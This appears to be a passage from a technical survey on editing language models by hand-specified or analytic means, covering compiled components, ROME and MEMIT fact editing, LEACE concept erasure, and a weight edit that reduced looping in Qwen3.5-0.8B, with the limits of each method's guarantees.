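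The inserted function can be trained rather than specified by hand. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, trained a small story generator and compiled it into 40 extra layers in front of Qwen3.5-0.8B. They constrained each of the generator's hidden units during training to test whether a whole-number sum z has reached a threshold θ. The compiled unit uses the same test as the five-unit controller. Because bfloat16 represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, the test is exact if z can take at most 512 consecutive values.

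The specification is the generator's own whole-number version, which the compiled copy matched exactly in runs of 300 characters. As with a lookup table filled in from a trained network, the construction justifies the copy but is no evidence of the original's quality. The generator's stories lose track of who is in them within a few sentences, and it predicts text less well than a small unrestricted model, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894.

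In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) also start from a program, but use gradient training to transfer its behaviour to a pretrained model. They did this for three algorithms written in RASP. After training, they could read the program's variables from part of the residual stream, and the model did better than their baseline on inputs unlike the training data. This suggests that the model learned something close to the algorithm. But the final weights come from training, so a proof about the original program does not carry over to them.

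### The interface problem

An exact component is useful only if the learned part calls it at the right time, gives it the right input and uses the result correctly. No derivation covers these steps, because nobody has an exact specification of when a conversation should include a story or which sum answers a word problem. This is the embedding gap again, with a learned network in place of the surrounding code.

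Chawla and Dhiman use Qwen for the first decision, which is whether the user wants a story. For each message, a program compares the scores that Qwen gives to "yes" and "no" when asked this question. This method classified 56 of 60 messages correctly, including all 30 story requests. The four messages wrongly sent to the generator were a request for a haiku, a request for a limerick, a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower and a question about a story that the user had already read. In each case, the compiled generator was the wrong component to use, even if it matched its specification perfectly.

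Sah's circuit recognises expressions itself, which removes this dependence for a fixed set of formats. It does nothing for expressions outside those formats, such as "888+-25=", which it misses because "+-" is a single token in the models' vocabularies. The pretrained model then answers without the circuit, and a reader cannot tell from the answer that the guarantee no longer applies.

The circuit evaluates the expressions it recognises, even when the language model has written the wrong one for the problem. If a problem requires 64 − 15 and the model writes 64 + 15, the circuit will correctly return 79. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems, the circuit raised Granite's score only from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen's from 75.6% to 76.4%. The circuit does not evaluate expressions with dollar signs, and many of the remaining errors are probably in the reasoning rather than the arithmetic.

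The learned part can also misuse a correct result. An early version of the Granite circuit wrote every digit as a separate token, although Granite normally stores up to three digits in one token. Correct answers on 60 word problems fell from 41 to 22. In 18 of the 19 lost problems, the circuit had calculated correctly. For example, Granite copied the tokens 6 and 4 as 6.4, and it followed a correct 5 × 250 = 1250 with "Wait, that's wrong". Sah confirmed the cause in two of the problems by giving the unmodified model the same separate digits, and it made the same kind of mistake.

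Writing the answers in Granite's usual tokens raised the score to 42 out of 60, but it also made the language model more likely to add digits after the circuit's answer. For "5284 + -57=", the circuit wrote 5227 and stopped, and the language model then added 84, giving 522784. This happened in about 2.3% of sums given without surrounding text. A proof that the circuit's digits are correct does not rule out this error.

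Designers can narrow the interface by giving the learned part less control. For example, while LM² writes a story, a flag makes Qwen's original layers contribute zero, so they cannot alter the characters. A similar rule could force a break after the last digit of a sum. Designers could then try to prove the full output correct for expressions in a fixed format, though the proof would still not cover word problems.

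### Editing a stored fact

A closed-form edit adds no component to the network, so there is none that the network could call incorrectly. However, the formula acts on learned vectors, and the designer has to guess which ones correspond to the behaviour that should change.

*Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), the method of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value Wk for each key k. To change the continuation of "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" from France to England, an example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the method takes the key k* that this prompt produces and finds a value v* that leads to "England". It then adds

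Δ = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C records the average products of the entries of ordinary keys. Multiplying Δ by k* gives v* − Wk*, so the new matrix returns exactly v* for that key. Among all changes that do this, Δ has the smallest average effect on ordinary keys.

The same formula shows what happens to any other key k. Its value changes by

Δk = s(k)(v* − Wk*), where s(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

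If a paraphrase produces a key with s = 0.6, it receives only 60% of the change, which may not be enough to alter the answer. An unrelated fact with s = 0.3 receives 30% of the change, though it should receive none. The algebra guarantees the result only at k*, but the edit is meant to produce the new answer for every paraphrase and leave other facts unchanged. Which keys correspond to paraphrases and which to other facts depends on the learned layers before W.

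MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With the new keys as the columns of K and their target values as the columns of M, the change to each layer, as given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), is

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

This is a least-squares solution, like the decoders of the Neural Engineering Framework. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances new values against old ones. MEMIT therefore does not give even the edited key its exact target value. For a single fact with a = kᵀC⁻¹k, it moves the output a/(1 + a) of the way to the target, or 90% if a = 9.

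Gradient descent finds the target values, so only the final solve is analytic. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) allows up to 25 steps per value.

Both original papers report that edits work in only one direction. Changing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", because the two sentences have different subjects and so produce different keys. Repeated edits also interfere with one another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to the language model GPT-J one fact at a time and found a steady rise in errors on neighbouring facts. The model also lost some earlier edits, though it lost almost three times as many with ROME.

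More recent results are better when the new facts stay outside the learned weights. Kim's language model combines frozen tables with a trained transformer and stores edits in an external layer. After 10,000 edits, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases correctly, and 98.2% of unrelated answers stayed the same. The 1.8% that changed show that a system with a separate store still needs a way to determine which questions an edit applies to.

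### Erasing a concept

The edit with the clearest theorem removes information instead of adding it. *LEACE* (2023) starts from vectors x with a label Z, such as whether a text is about a man or a woman, and changes the vectors as little as possible so that no linear classifier can learn the label from them. For a label with two values, the formula is

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects them onto the direction in which the two groups' means differ, and Σ^(1/2) reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original vectors makes the two means equal.

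Equal means are enough for the theorem. A linear classifier gives each vector x a score w · x + b, so the average score is the same in both groups. If the loss is convex, as the usual training losses for linear classifiers are, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the average score. Giving every vector that average score therefore results in an average loss no higher than the classifier's.

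This is a statement about average loss, and a simple threshold can still separate the groups well. Suppose the vectors are single numbers and the groups are equally common. Group B always has the value 0, while group A has the value 1 in three cases out of four and −3 in the fourth. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But the rule "A if x is above 1/2" is right 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about ranking, which also applies here, since a random member of A has a higher value than a member of B 75% of the time.

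The theorem does not cover non-linear classifiers either, and the layers after the edit are non-linear. Two ReLU units can separate the groups by computing the absolute value of x, which is positive for everyone in group A and zero for everyone in B. A user who wants the model to ignore the concept therefore gets only a weaker guarantee, that linear classifiers cannot reduce their average loss. This guarantee holds only for the data distribution used to compute the means and covariances.

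### The edit that stopped a model from looping

Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it reaches its token limit. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics without gradient training, using at most 50 runs of the model. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

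Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one in each pair with repetitive reasoning and one without. It averaged the model's internal vectors over each kind of text and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the "loop direction" u. Then it chose 64 columns w_j from a weight matrix in each of two layers and replaced each with

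w_j − 6(uᵀw_j)u.

If a column used to write an amount a in the direction u, it now writes a − 6a = −5a, and what it writes in directions orthogonal to u is unchanged. This is exact apart from rounding, but it does not prove that the new weights prevent loops, which depends on whether u represents looping and on how 24 layers respond to the change.

Barry replaced Astra's search for columns and strengths with a linear program. The edit adds (v · h)u to the residual stream, where h is the layer's internal vector at a token and v contains one strength for each column. He minimised the total size of v while requiring v · h to be at most −δ at tokens inside loops and between −ε and ε at productive tokens. No v met every condition, so he changed the program to penalise violations instead. He then kept eight columns per layer.

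| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Linear program, u from the model's own loops | 16,271 | 47.8% |

The solver's guarantee covers only the penalised conditions on the recorded tokens. As with least squares, it does not bound what happens on any particular new problem. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that Astra's edit is equivalent to activation steering, an established method that pushes a model's internal vectors in a chosen direction. This equivalence is also exact, but it does not predict the score either.

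The experiments suggest that the edit restores an ability the model already had. Syed (2026) found in *A Bias in Disguise* that unedited Qwen scores 41.0% with its reasoning mode switched off. In his reproduction, the model with Astra's edit scored 52.1%, but its score without reasoning fell to 37.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. The improvement also requires long answers. The edited model scored 6.7% when only answers that finished within 4,096 tokens were counted. Maier adds that Astra made only one attempt with each budget, and that an edit made with 25 runs of the model reached 14.1%.

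Changing few weights does not show that a repair is precise. Syed used gradient training to change 139,750 weights at random positions, about as many as Astra changed, and the model scored 43.4% within 4,096 tokens. With 1,398 weights, it scored 16.3% when the positions were random and 42.9% when they were chosen by gradient size.

A direction such as u also has meaning only within one trained network. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that calculate edits from a network's weights. Copying a finished edit to an independently trained network did not reproduce its benefit, but running the program again on that network did. Separately trained networks probably use different directions for the same purpose. Further training could also change these directions, so a developer who retrains Qwen may have to recompute u and repeat the tests for loops.
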